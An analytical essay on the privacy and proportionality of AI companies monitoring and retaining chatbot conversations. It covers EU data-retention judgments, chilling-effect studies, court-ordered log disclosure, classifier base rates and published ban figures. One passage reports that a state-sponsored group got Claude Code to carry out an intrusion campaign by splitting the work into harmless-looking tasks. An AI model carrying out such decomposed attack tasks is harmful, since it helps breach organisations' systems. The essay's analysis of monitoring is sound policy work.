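Companies can defend monitoring by saying that software does nearly all the reading. Lawyers and officials disagree about how much this matters. One view is that software spares people's privacy because humans have less to look at. Another is that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, whoever or whatever does the processing. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues it mattered to him that machine selection at first happens without "being apparent to human consciousness". A police lawyer would first ask whether a human should be doing such a thing at all. In that lawyer's view, if a human shouldn't do it, a computer shouldn't either, but if a human should, using a computer might be less intrusive.

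A teenager who asks a chatbot about a rash wants a program to process her words. A monitoring classifier is a second program that processes the same words to assess her, which is not a purpose she chose. This is an interference even if no person ever learns of the rash, but it seems slight as long as the software stores nothing when it finds nothing. The judges in the Bridges case likewise treated the scan of an unmatched face as an intrusion, but a negligible one.

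The comparison fails once the company keeps the conversation. If it stores every message for 30 days in case a pattern emerges, an employee can read any of them on day 29, so the claim that "only software reads it" is a prediction about what the staff will do.

Software can also read every conversation, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users could never hire enough people to do so. Without classifiers, the company would have to choose suspects on some other ground. Automation makes each reading less intrusive, but it also makes it possible to read everyone's conversations. People still have to read some of them. Janjeva and colleagues expect that the less certain an algorithm is, the more material people will have to inspect, so a poor classifier intrudes more than a good one even if both run on the same messages. An assessor should therefore ask how many conversations people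 read each month, because "a human is involved" can describe ten conversations or ten million.

A provider can also build a system whose conversations it cannot read. On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes a user's conversation with Meta's AI on hardware the company cannot access. Christakis notes that this makes it hard for anyone to obtain the conversation from Meta, but also leaves Meta unable to step in if the user is planning to hurt someone.

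### Whether people stop reading and asking

Monitoring may harm people who are never flagged, if they avoid lawful subjects because someone might be watching. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*. Most of the evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used Wikipedia's public page-view counts to track monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. It used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards. Views fell by roughly a fifth after the disclosures, and a trend that had been rising turned downward.

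However, view counts do not show why people avoided an article, and they also depend on the news. A war or an attack can send thousands of people to an article about terrorism for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar result with different data in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They had people rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get someone into trouble, then compared Google search volumes before and after June 2013. Searches fell by only a few percent for the terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. In 2017, Penney followed his Wikipedia study with a survey of about 1,200 American internet users. About six in ten said that government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. Such surveys probably overstate the effect, since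 people can say they would be careful without changing what they do.

Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found from search and browsing records that interest in privacy rose briefly after the disclosures, but people's behaviour hardly changed in the longer run. This doesn't directly contradict Penney, because someone can avoid the article on car bombs without installing privacy software, but it makes it harder to believe that the disclosures left most people permanently more cautious.

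A chilling effect therefore seems real, but its size and duration are uncertain, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to AI companies. All four studies concern state surveillance. People may fear a company less than a state, or more if they know it can call the police. They also tell a chatbot far more than they tell an encyclopedia. A nurse who wonders how much of a drug is fatal can read an article without explaining why, but she may have to describe the patient to get a useful answer from a chatbot.

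Any lawful measure will have some chilling effect, which belongs in the description. People hold back only if they know about a measure, but a measure imposed by a state must be public to pass the legality step. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet about its monitoring.

### The court order that overrode "delete"

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, at their request, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, which it would normally have erased within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers, except those with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. It did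 not affect Enterprise or Edu customers.

The duty ended on September 26, 2025. For about four months, OpenAI had had to keep deleted chats indefinitely instead of for 30 days, although its own plans had not changed. In late October it was still holding some data from April to September of that year because the newspaper continued to demand it. The company said that only a small legal and security team could access this data.

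The publishers also wanted to read conversations. On November 7 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she refused to reconsider in December because the company had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that it had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted the use of the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. In March Wang added another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

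The judges considered some of the same questions as the proportionality test. OpenAI had proposed a milder alternative, searching for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and handing over only those, but Wang rejected it (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Stein held that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*). But the users who wrote the conversations were not parties to the case. OpenAI argued for their privacy, and it had its own reasons for keeping the logs from its opponents.

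The sample of 20 million covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore came from the history that ChatGPT stores by default, which users had kept for convenience, and not from the deleted conversations that the 2025 order preserved. OpenAI removed personal details from the logs, but Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly. Software can easily find names, but it is much harder to disguise a man who describes his divorce, his village and his rare illness in one conversation.

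### The identity documents held for Discord

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an attacker had obtained data through an outside company that handled its customer support. The data included photographs of identity documents, such as passports and driving licences, from about 70,000 users. Many had submitted the photographs to appeal a decision about their age. The attacker also accessed some users' names, email addresses and messages to support staff, and tried to extort money from Discord.

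Describing the age check as "we verify the user's age" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the two facts that mattered here: an outside company could see the documents, and someone kept them after the check, which takes only minutes. The harm also lasts longer than in most leaks, because people can change a password but keep the same face and date of birth. Any AI company that asks for identity documents, including Anthropic, takes on this risk. The risk is greater if the company stores the documents with the conversations, because a thief would then learn who wrote each one.

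### One phrase for two measures

Google Cloud's ordinary monitoring is a fairly mild measure. The second one in the table is invented, and severe.

| Question | Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Invented consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company collect? | Prompts that it needs to investigate suspicious activity | Every prompt, answer and file, with the user's name and a passport scan |
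| From whom? | Customers on the standard online terms | All users, including teenagers |
| For how long? | Up to 90 days | Five years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Who or what reads it? | Classifiers first, then authorised employees if necessary | Classifiers, and contractors who also read random samples |
| What follows from a flag? | Google may ask the customer to explain; it may suspend customers who do not respond or whose abuse is repeated or severe | Software closes the account and alerts the police, without notice or appeal |
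| Who else can obtain it? | Courts and police, by legal process | Courts, police and any "trusted partner" the company chooses |
| Can people avoid it? | Yes, with a master agreement or another provider | Only by giving up the service |

Either company could truthfully write "we log for safety" in its terms. A user who read that phrase could not tell whether a bad joke would lead to nothing, an email or a visit from the police. A regulator could not look for a milder version either, because the phrase doesn't reveal that the second company stores harmless conversations.

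Publishing only the retention period would not help much, because how deeply logging intrudes also depends on which prompts are kept. Google keeps suspicious prompts on Google Cloud for up to 90 days and all prompts to the Gemini API for 55 days, including those in which its software finds nothing wrong. A customer who compared only the periods might mistake the Gemini API's policy for the milder one.

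The mild measure isn't mild for everyone, because a clinic that builds an appointment assistant on Google Cloud can negotiate a master agreement but its patients can't. An assessor would also want to know what share of prompts the classifiers flag, since a system that flags one in a million intrudes far less than one that flags one in fifty. The invented service would be much easier to defend if it deleted unflagged conversations after a month, discarded the passport scans once it had checked them, and had an employee read a conversation before anyone called the police.

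## Stating the aim and showing that the threat is real

A company that writes "we log for safety" does not say which danger it wants to prevent. Almost any measure helps "safety" a little, so a judge could hardly find one unsuitable. Such a vague aim also lets the company use the data in new ways later without changing its terms.

Companies and governments use the word for at least seven aims: preventing weapons that could kill large numbers of people, serious cyberattacks, violence by individuals, harm to minors, fraud, breaches of export controls, and the copying of models by competitors. (A competitor can copy a model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.)

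### One archive, two aims

Suppose a company stores every prompt and answer for 30 days under the user's account. If it wants to stop someone from making a biological weapon, it has a reasonable case at this step. The aim is serious because such a weapon could kill thousands of people. The person might also spread the questions over several weeks, so the company may need the stored text to connect them. The measure could still fail at a later step.

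If the company wants to stop competitors from copying its model, the same archive is very hard to defend. The harm is mainly lost revenue. A copier has to send an enormous number of requests, so the company could start with accounts with unusually heavy use and read text only from those. Keeping a pensioner's questions about his tax return for a month does nothing to stop copying.

The company might reply that copied models often lack the original's safeguards, so copying also helps people who want to build weapons. That may be true, but then the aim is to stop people from building weapons, and the company would have to show that copies reach such people and help them do something they couldn't do with models already available.

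### How the EU's highest court ranks aims

The EU's Court of Justice has ranked public aims in more detail than most courts, in a series of cases about laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. National security comes first, then combating serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security, then combating crime in general. The more serious the interference with privacy, the higher the aim has to rank.

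The records are mostly *traffic data*, which show who contacted whom, when and how, and *location data*, which show where a phone was. Some cases also concern *IP addresses*, the numbers that identify internet connections.

| Judgment | Data and period in the law | Aim of the law | What the court allowed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Everyone's traffic and location data, for 6 to 24 months | Fighting serious crime, such as terrorism | Nothing under this law, which it declared invalid |
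| *Tele2* (2016) | Everyone's traffic and location data; up to 12 months in Britain | Fighting crime | Targeted retention against serious crime, for as long as strictly necessary |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Everyone's traffic and location data | A long list, from national security to crime in general | General retention during a serious threat to national security, for a limited but renewable period; general retention of IP addresses against serious crime, for a limited period; users' identities, with no set limit |
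| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Most traffic data for 10 weeks, location data for 4 | Prosecuting very serious crime and preventing specific dangers, such as threats to life | The same exceptions as in 2020, but not this law |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | IP addresses and the identities behind them | Stopping online copyright infringement | General retention and identification of suspects, for as long as strictly necessary, if companies store the types of data separately |

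The first of these laws, an EU directive, did not let companies keep the content of communications, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). The judges still found its interference with privacy particularly serious because the records, taken together, could reveal people's daily habits, movements and relationships.

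In *Tele2*, the Court of Justice of the European Union objected that general data retention laws covered people with not even a remote connection to serious crime and made no exception for professions bound to secrecy. It accepted targeted retention, for example in an area where objective evidence shows a high risk of serious offences.

In the same judgment, the court said the laws did not violate the "essence" of the right to privacy because they left out the content of communications. A law that made AI companies keep every prompt would cover content, so it might violate the essence of the right, and no benefit can justify such a violation. A court could avoid this conclusion by treating a prompt as an instruction to a machine rather than a message to a person, though people now write to chatbots much as they write to friends.

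It would be hard to exempt an AI law from the ranking by arguing that a chatbot is not a telephone company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020) explains that the judges read the GDPR as similarly limiting laws that make hosting services keep everyone's personal data.

Germany tried to save its data retention law by making it milder. It excluded content, websites visited and emails, as well as calls to and from registered helplines and similar bodies, and it set much shorter retention periods than other countries had. But the register held only 1,300 entries, so the law still covered doctors, lawyers and journalists. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022) rejected the argument that a short period made the interference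 slight. The seriousness of the interference depends on what the data could reveal, and nobody can know that about a particular person before looking at the data. If a state ordered AI companies to keep all prompts for 30 days, they would have to keep more revealing data than Germany's location records, and keep it slightly longer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) was more lenient about identity checks. In a case about Irish telephone records, it held that EU law lets a state require shops to check and register the identity of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. A law requiring AI companies to record who their customers are could therefore probably be justified by a less serious aim than one requiring them to keep what customers write.

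The 2024 case concerned Hadopi, a French scheme that sends warnings to people suspected of sharing copyrighted works. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) explains that officials send internet providers several million automated requests a year to identify the people behind IP addresses. In 2020 the court had treated keeping everyone's IP addresses as a serious interference that only an aim such as fighting serious crime could justify, and copyright infringement is usually a much smaller matter.

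In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless allowed the scheme, on conditions. Providers must keep IP addresses, identities and other data in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Officials may use the addresses only to identify suspects. If someone is caught repeatedly, officials need approval from a court or independent body before linking the person's identity to the titles of the works. *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group that lost the case, complains that the court "considerably watered down" its earlier decisions and allowed mass access for "petty purposes". EDRi, an association of such groups, thinks the court made the conditions to fit Hadopi and doubts that providers' current practices meet them.

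The result means that better technical design can make a less important aim sufficient to justify an intrusion on privacy. An AI company that separated prompts from names could try the same argument, but it would be harder to make than for an internet provider, because a long conversation often reveals who wrote it, whereas an IP address reveals little without a name attached.

### When a threat is "genuine and present or foreseeable"

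The Court of Justice of the European Union allows a state to order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data only when the state faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". In its 2020 judgment, the court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The state needs "sufficiently solid grounds" to believe it faces such a threat. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check this, and each order must have a time limit, although the state can renew it.

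In the Irish case, the European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime in the same way as a threat to national security. The court refused, reasoning that there is always some risk that someone will commit a terrible crime, whereas a threat to national security requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances". If a constant risk were enough, a state could keep everyone's records indefinitely.

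The weak point in this rule is that a state can renew a temporary order for as long as the threat persists, even for twenty years. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, told the Court of Justice that its case arose amid serious and persistent threats to national security. Rojszczak's *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* criticises the Conseil d'État's position after the 2020 judgment as a distortion. To keep the time limit effective, a reviewer should ask for new evidence at each renewal.

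The possibility that someone could use an AI model to design a virus is a permanent risk, which exists whatever else happens. An intelligence report that a particular group is trying to grow a pathogen and is using commercial models would very probably meet the requirement. A test showing that a new model gives beginners substantial help with such work falls between these cases, because it shows that an attack has become easier but not that anyone is preparing one. A court might accept that the test makes the threat foreseeable if the state could also point to people with the motive and the materials.

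The table places the seven aims in the court's ranking. The placements are estimates, since the judgments concern telephone and internet records.

| Aim | Likely rank | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing mass-casualty weapons | National security | Showing that a threat is concrete |
| Preventing serious cyberattacks | National security if essential services are at risk; otherwise serious crime | Security researchers ask many of the same questions |
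| Preventing violence by individuals | Serious crime; national security for some terrorism | The risk is permanent |
| Preventing harm to minors | Serious crime for sexual abuse; lower for unsuitable content | The phrase covers very different harms |
| Preventing fraud | Crime in general; serious crime for large organised schemes | The rank is often too low for a serious interference |
| Preventing breaches of export controls | Depends on what is exported and to whom | Few customers are relevant |
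| Preventing copying by competitors | Usually a commercial interest, below all three ranks | The public gains little |

The highest-ranking aims are often the hardest to support with evidence. A company can probably document fraud every week, but fraud seldom justifies storing everyone's conversations. Preventing a biological attack would justify far more, though the company may have no case to show. Violence by individuals is horrifying and certainly happens, yet under this ranking a state could not order general retention to prevent it. In the 2020 judgment, the court held that even the state's duty to protect children does not change this. That duty did help persuade the court to allow general retention of IP addresses, which may be the only clue to who shared abuse images.

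### What the evidence of AI misuse shows

Some of the best evidence concerns cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, the group split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and the model carried out most of them with little human help, though it sometimes invented login details that did not work. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the operation as an example of how attackers can build a more dangerous system around an existing model.

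This is a present threat from people with the intent and the means, and it supports the argument that a company has to connect separate requests. It doesn't show that the company had to keep every customer's prompts for 30 days to connect them, and it isn't evidence about biological weapons. The account comes from the company whose monitoring it describes. Such reports cover only the misuse that a company noticed and chose to publish, so a regulator can't tell from them how common misuse is. A company that asks for permission to monitor everyone should give the regulator the number of confirmed cases for each aim, even where that number is zero.

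Outside assessments can correct for a company's interest in making its model sound formidable. If an outside tester found that a new model was much better than its rivals at exploiting software flaws, serious attacks with it would be more foreseeable. But the finding would not show how customers use the model. The case for special rules on this model would also weaken once other models caught up, and the company would then need new evidence or a different rule.

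On biological weapons, de Mello Barreto pointed out in March 2025 that models could already supply detailed laboratory protocols and that researchers had used language models to instruct laboratory robots. Both examples show what models can do, but he named no attacker. He also mentioned an FBI warning that criminals were using AI to hack financial networks, and an Iranian government disinformation operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The Iranian case is real misuse, but a company could not use it to justify storing prompts to prevent epidemics. Threat assessments often combine such examples, which makes the evidence for any one aim look stronger than it is. His example of the Triton malware, which attackers used in 2017 against safety systems at petrochemical plants, shows that people want to cause this kind of damage, but not that they need AI to do it.

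Testing a model before release can't settle whether the threat is real either. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a model, because users can add tools, give it more computing time or combine it with secret data. For example, DeepMind's Big Sleep system found a previously unknown software flaw after engineers connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. A reassuring test result therefore doesn't rule out a threat. Results that do show a threat may also soon be out of date.

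The authors recommend asking what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Answering that question would also improve the threat statements that companies give regulators. A statement such as "our model could assist attackers" is almost impossible to check, but an outside tester could try to confirm that "someone with a month, a few thousand dollars and no training in security could use this model to break into a typical hospital network." The separate question of whether monitoring would stop that person belongs to the suitability step.

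### Using the data for something else

Measures typically fail at this step because someone uses the data for a purpose that could never have justified collecting them. In Lithuania, the authorities dismissed a public prosecutor for passing information to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. They relied on telephone records that companies had kept and handed over to combat serious crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the records could not be used this way (*The Directive on privacy and electronic communications precludes the use*, 2023). Combating misconduct in office is important, but less so than combating serious crime, which was the only purpose for which the records had been available.

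As a rule, the authorities can use retained data only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. In the Irish case, Denmark argued that if companies were already storing everyone's data because of a threat to national security, detectives should be able to use the data to solve a murder. The court rejected this because detectives' access would then depend on whether the country happened to face such a threat at the time, and the ban on storing everyone's data to fight crime would lose its effect.

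With prompts, such a change could happen through a series of reasonable requests. Suppose a company stores conversations to catch people who attack computer networks. In spring, its fraud team asks to search them for a gang that is robbing pensioners. In summer, its lawyers ask to check whether a competitor is copying the model. By autumn, the personnel department is looking for the employee who described an unreleased product to a chatbot. Nobody has proposed spying on staff, and the first request may have been a good idea, but the company would not have won approval for the archive if it had listed all four uses at the start.

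A ban on new uses can hinder the police even when a life is at risk. A reviewer looking for network attacks might find a message from a man who is planning to kill his wife. If the state had ordered the archive for national security, the court's rule would keep detectives from using it in a criminal case. Adding threats to life to the archive's original aims would weaken its whole legal basis, because preventing a murder counts as fighting serious crime, which does not justify keeping everyone's data. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between a large archive with very few permitted uses and a smaller one that the police can use more freely. A company that keeps prompts on its own initiative has more freedom, particularly in an emergency, but it should still decide how to handle such a message before a reviewer finds one.

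### Writing an aim that holds

A well-drafted aim names the harm, the product and the people the company is looking for. It rules out other uses and expires unless someone renews it. An invented example for a company might read:

> We keep prompts and answers from Model X for up to 30 days to detect people who use it to break into hospital, energy, water or payment systems, including people who spread the work over many requests. We do not use this archive for training, advertising, personnel matters or protecting the model from copying. If a reviewer finds an immediate threat to someone's life, we may report it to the emergency services. This purpose ends on June 30, 2027 unless an independent reviewer confirms, on published evidence, that attacks on these systems remain a present or foreseeable threat.

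A regulator can test almost every part of this. If Model X is no better at such attacks than freely available models, the company loses much of its argument. If its fraud team searches the archive, the company has broken a published promise. The exception for threats to life is narrow, and users can read about it in advance. A clause allowing "other compatible safety purposes" would remove most of these limits.

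The list of excluded uses matters because people who later want the data for those uses will usually have a good reason. The company should also record who searches the archive and why, because without that record nobody outside could tell whether it keeps its promise.

The wording binds the company, but no company can make it bind a court that orders disclosure in a lawsuit, as the order against OpenAI showed. A legislature can restrict such orders by statute. Without a statute, the company can protect users from new uses only by deleting the conversations sooner or not keeping them.

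## Judging whether a measure works: the evidence to ask for

A clear aim, such as catching people who use a model to break into hospitals, does not show that keeping everyone's prompts for 30 days would catch them. Courts examine this at the suitability step, but they usually require little. According to Department of Justice Canada, the country's Supreme Court has described the requirement as "not particularly onerous", and a law can pass even if only some of its applications further the aim. *Protecting Rights in the Policy Process* (Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2021) cites a comparative study which found that the highest courts in Germany, Israel, Poland and Canada typically settle the question in a sentence or two. Many courts accept policymakers' own statements that a measure will work, without insisting on evidence.

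Judges have some reason for this restraint, since they know less than officials about what works and see a measure only after someone has chosen it. A company that designs a monitoring system, or a regulator that approves one, is in a better position to judge whether it will work. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan expect policymakers to look for the option most likely to succeed and to estimate its chances from research, pilot programmes and experience elsewhere.

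### Why measures that cover everyone need more

If the police read a man's messages because his sister reported a threat, her report partly justifies the intrusion. A measure that covers everyone has no such justification for almost all the people it affects, so its results have to justify it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020) advises EU lawmakers that a measure should be "genuinely effective", which is a higher standard than being plausible.

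AI companies can also produce the evidence. Canadian courts may accept reason and logic alone where nobody could have developed scientific evidence, but a company that holds millions of conversations and a record of every flag can hardly claim it had no way to test its classifier.

EDRi (2019) wanted a stricter rule that no new measure could pass until someone had assessed how well existing ones with the same purpose work. An AI company would have to show what its refusals and bans miss before it stored anything. The rule is demanding, but without it a new measure gets credit for preventing harm that older ones already prevent.

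The usual objection to requiring trials is that new threats leave no time for them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August 7 the company had retrained the classifier, which sent biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests.

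This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a finished study before a company may act. But it also shows that the company could improve its first version within about two months. Anthropic's published result is incomplete because it gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses. The urgency argument is also weaker for measures that invade privacy, because nobody can undo a stranger's reading of a private conversation, while someone whose harmless question is blocked can ask again later.

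### Finding 1,200 people among 1.2 billion

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million (the *base rate*) is dangerous, or 1,200 people. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags 1,080 dangerous users and about 1.2 million harmless ones (*false positives*). Its *precision*, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

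The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Companies therefore add a second review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing what the user meant. If a second review keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones, 972 dangerous users and about 12,000 harmless ones remain flagged, and precision rises to about 7.5%. The two stages together miss 228 dangerous users. If people do the second review at five minutes per case, they need 100,000 hours.

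All these inputs are illustrative. The table shows what happens to the result when one of them changes.

| Changed assumption | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision | Precision after second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 1.2 million | 0.09% | 7.5% |
| The classifier catches every dangerous user | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 1,080 | 120,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
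| One user in 100,000 is dangerous | 10,800 | 1.2 million | 0.9% | 45% |
| One user in 10 million is dangerous | 108 | 1.2 million | 0.009% | 0.8% |

The base rate matters most, because nobody knows it and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Among the inputs a company can control, the false-positive rate matters most, and even a perfect detection rate would barely improve precision.

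Accuracy figures don't show any of this. The classifier in the example is right about 99.9% of users, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999%. Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people ignore how rare something is.

The base-rate problem affects much easier tasks too. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested software that looks for invented references in scientific papers. Even if 2% of references were invented, which is 20,000 times the base rate in the chatbot example, 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flagged would be real. The tool with the higher ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate is more precise at any base rate, so a company can find out which of two classifiers is more precise without knowing how many attackers it has.

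An assessor should also ask whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a share of users or of conversations. In the example it is a share of users. If the classifier instead judged each conversation, and each user had 100 conversations a year, it would wrongly flag about 9.5% of users at least once, or about 114 million people. This assumes that its mistakes are independent of each other, but in practice they would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as nurses and crime novelists. The figures for the second review similarly assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, but a reviewer who relies on the same signals will repeat many of the classifier's mistakes.

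A measure with low precision can still be suitable in law. The EU screens airline passengers' records with software, and the European Commission's own assessment found that five out of six people the software identified were false matches. The Court of Justice accepted the screening, provided that people check the matches. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that the rate of false matches alone shows the screening to be unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime. How much precision a measure needs depends on what happens after a flag. A precision of 0.09% may be tolerable if a flag only triggers a review by a second program. If the police visited everyone still flagged after the second review in the example, they would visit about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one.

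### How much harm the measure prevents

A classifier can find dangerous people without preventing much harm. The *marginal benefit* of a measure, meaning what it adds to existing protections, is roughly:

expected harm × share passing through this provider × detection rate × share stopped in time × share not displaced

Suppose that existing protections leave 1,000 units of expected harm a year, where a unit could be a death or a million dollars of damage. If 30% of the harm involves this provider's model, the measure can affect 300 units at most. If monitoring detects 40% of that, it detects 120 units. If the company or the police act in time in half of those cases, they block 60 units. If 60% of the blocked harm happens anyway through another model, the measure prevents 24 units, or 2.4% of the original total.

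The detection rate of 40% is lower than in the screening example because real attackers try to hide. Even perfect detection would raise the result only to 60 units, so a company that spends all its effort on a better classifier may be working on the wrong part of the problem.

Detecting a threat also does not mean that anyone acts in time. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting in Canada, without telling the police. The share of harmful activity that passes through one provider is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of their work, so a provider may see only one harmless-looking piece of an operation.

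The percentages have to be shares of harm, but companies usually count people. Suppose a few careful attackers would cause 800 of the 1,000 units of harm, and many careless ones the other 200. Monitoring detects only 10% of the harm from the careful group, and 90% of that detected harm is displaced. With the other figures unchanged, the measure prevents 1.2 units of harm from the careful attackers and 4.8 from the careless ones. It therefore prevents 6 units in total instead of 24, although the company could truthfully report that it catches about 40% of the attackers it sees.

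The formula leaves out deterrence. Someone who knows about the monitoring may never attempt misuse, and a company with evidence of this effect could add it to the formula. A measure with a result of 2.4% could still be worthwhile, because saving 24 lives would be a large benefit for a slight intrusion.

### Where blocked users go

A person who loses access to one model may give up, open another account, move to another company or run an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters are published. People can run such a model on their own machines, where no provider sees the conversations.

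How many people make that move depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Goemans and colleagues warn that malicious users may turn to open-weight models as the gap between these and the leading commercial models shrinks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Major providers already run the technology behind fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself. Commercial monitoring works best against people with modest skills who use a company's service.

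Displacement therefore depends on what the measure is meant to prevent. A teenager who tells a chatbot about plans to attack classmates probably hasn't compared how long providers keep data and may not switch, while a state hacking group can change models within a day. The same monitoring system could be fairly effective against violence by individuals and almost useless against espionage, so a company should estimate displacement separately for each aim.

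Users displaced by a ban may be less dangerous than before. A weaker model may give them worse help, and changing tools takes time, during which someone may notice them or they may change their minds. But a ban can do harm if it moves a dangerous person from a service that would have detected the danger to one that has no monitoring.

A single provider can measure little of this. It can count banned users who return under new names, but it can't tell whether the others have moved to another service or given up. Providers could learn more by comparing signals about banned accounts, although this would send personal data to more companies and would need its own justification. At the least, a company should revise its estimate of the share who give up whenever an open-weight model catches up with the product it monitors. If the estimate was 40% when the company introduced the measure and is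 10% a year later, the measure has lost three quarters of its benefit but is just as intrusive.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. Audits come last because they make the other kinds more credible, although an audit of weak evidence is still weak evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
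| Counts of banned accounts | The company enforces its rules | Whether the banned users were dangerous and what they did next |
| Single cases | The measure has caught a real attacker | How often it fails, and whether something milder would have worked |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Misuse changed after the measure began | Whether something else caused the change |
| Tests with planted cases | How much misuse of known kinds the measure catches | Whether real attackers behave like the testers |
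| Staged rollouts | How much difference the measure makes | Effects on rare events |
| Independent audits | The figures are honest and complete | Whatever the audited evidence leaves open |

Providers publish counts of bans most readily. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its January edition. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, so a student who wrote an essay from such a country counts as much as a hacker. The almost eightfold increase therefore does not show that Claude became eight times safer or attracted eight times as many criminals.

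The figures on appeals are more useful. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1,500 reversals and 36,000 appeals for the second half of 2024, or about 4%. If the 42,000 reversals were right, at least that many bans were mistakes. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since spammers with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

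Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many reports they send to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. This breakdown helps because a match with a known image is much more reliable than a classifier's judgment. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period. It also counts government requests for data, but not banned accounts or mistakes. The number of reports depends on how many people upload images and how cautious the company is, so OpenAI's larger number does not mean that its monitoring is better or its users are worse.

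Published rates also need careful reading. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards sent users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't show how often the switch was justified. If attackers are rare, nearly all of the redirected sessions were harmless.

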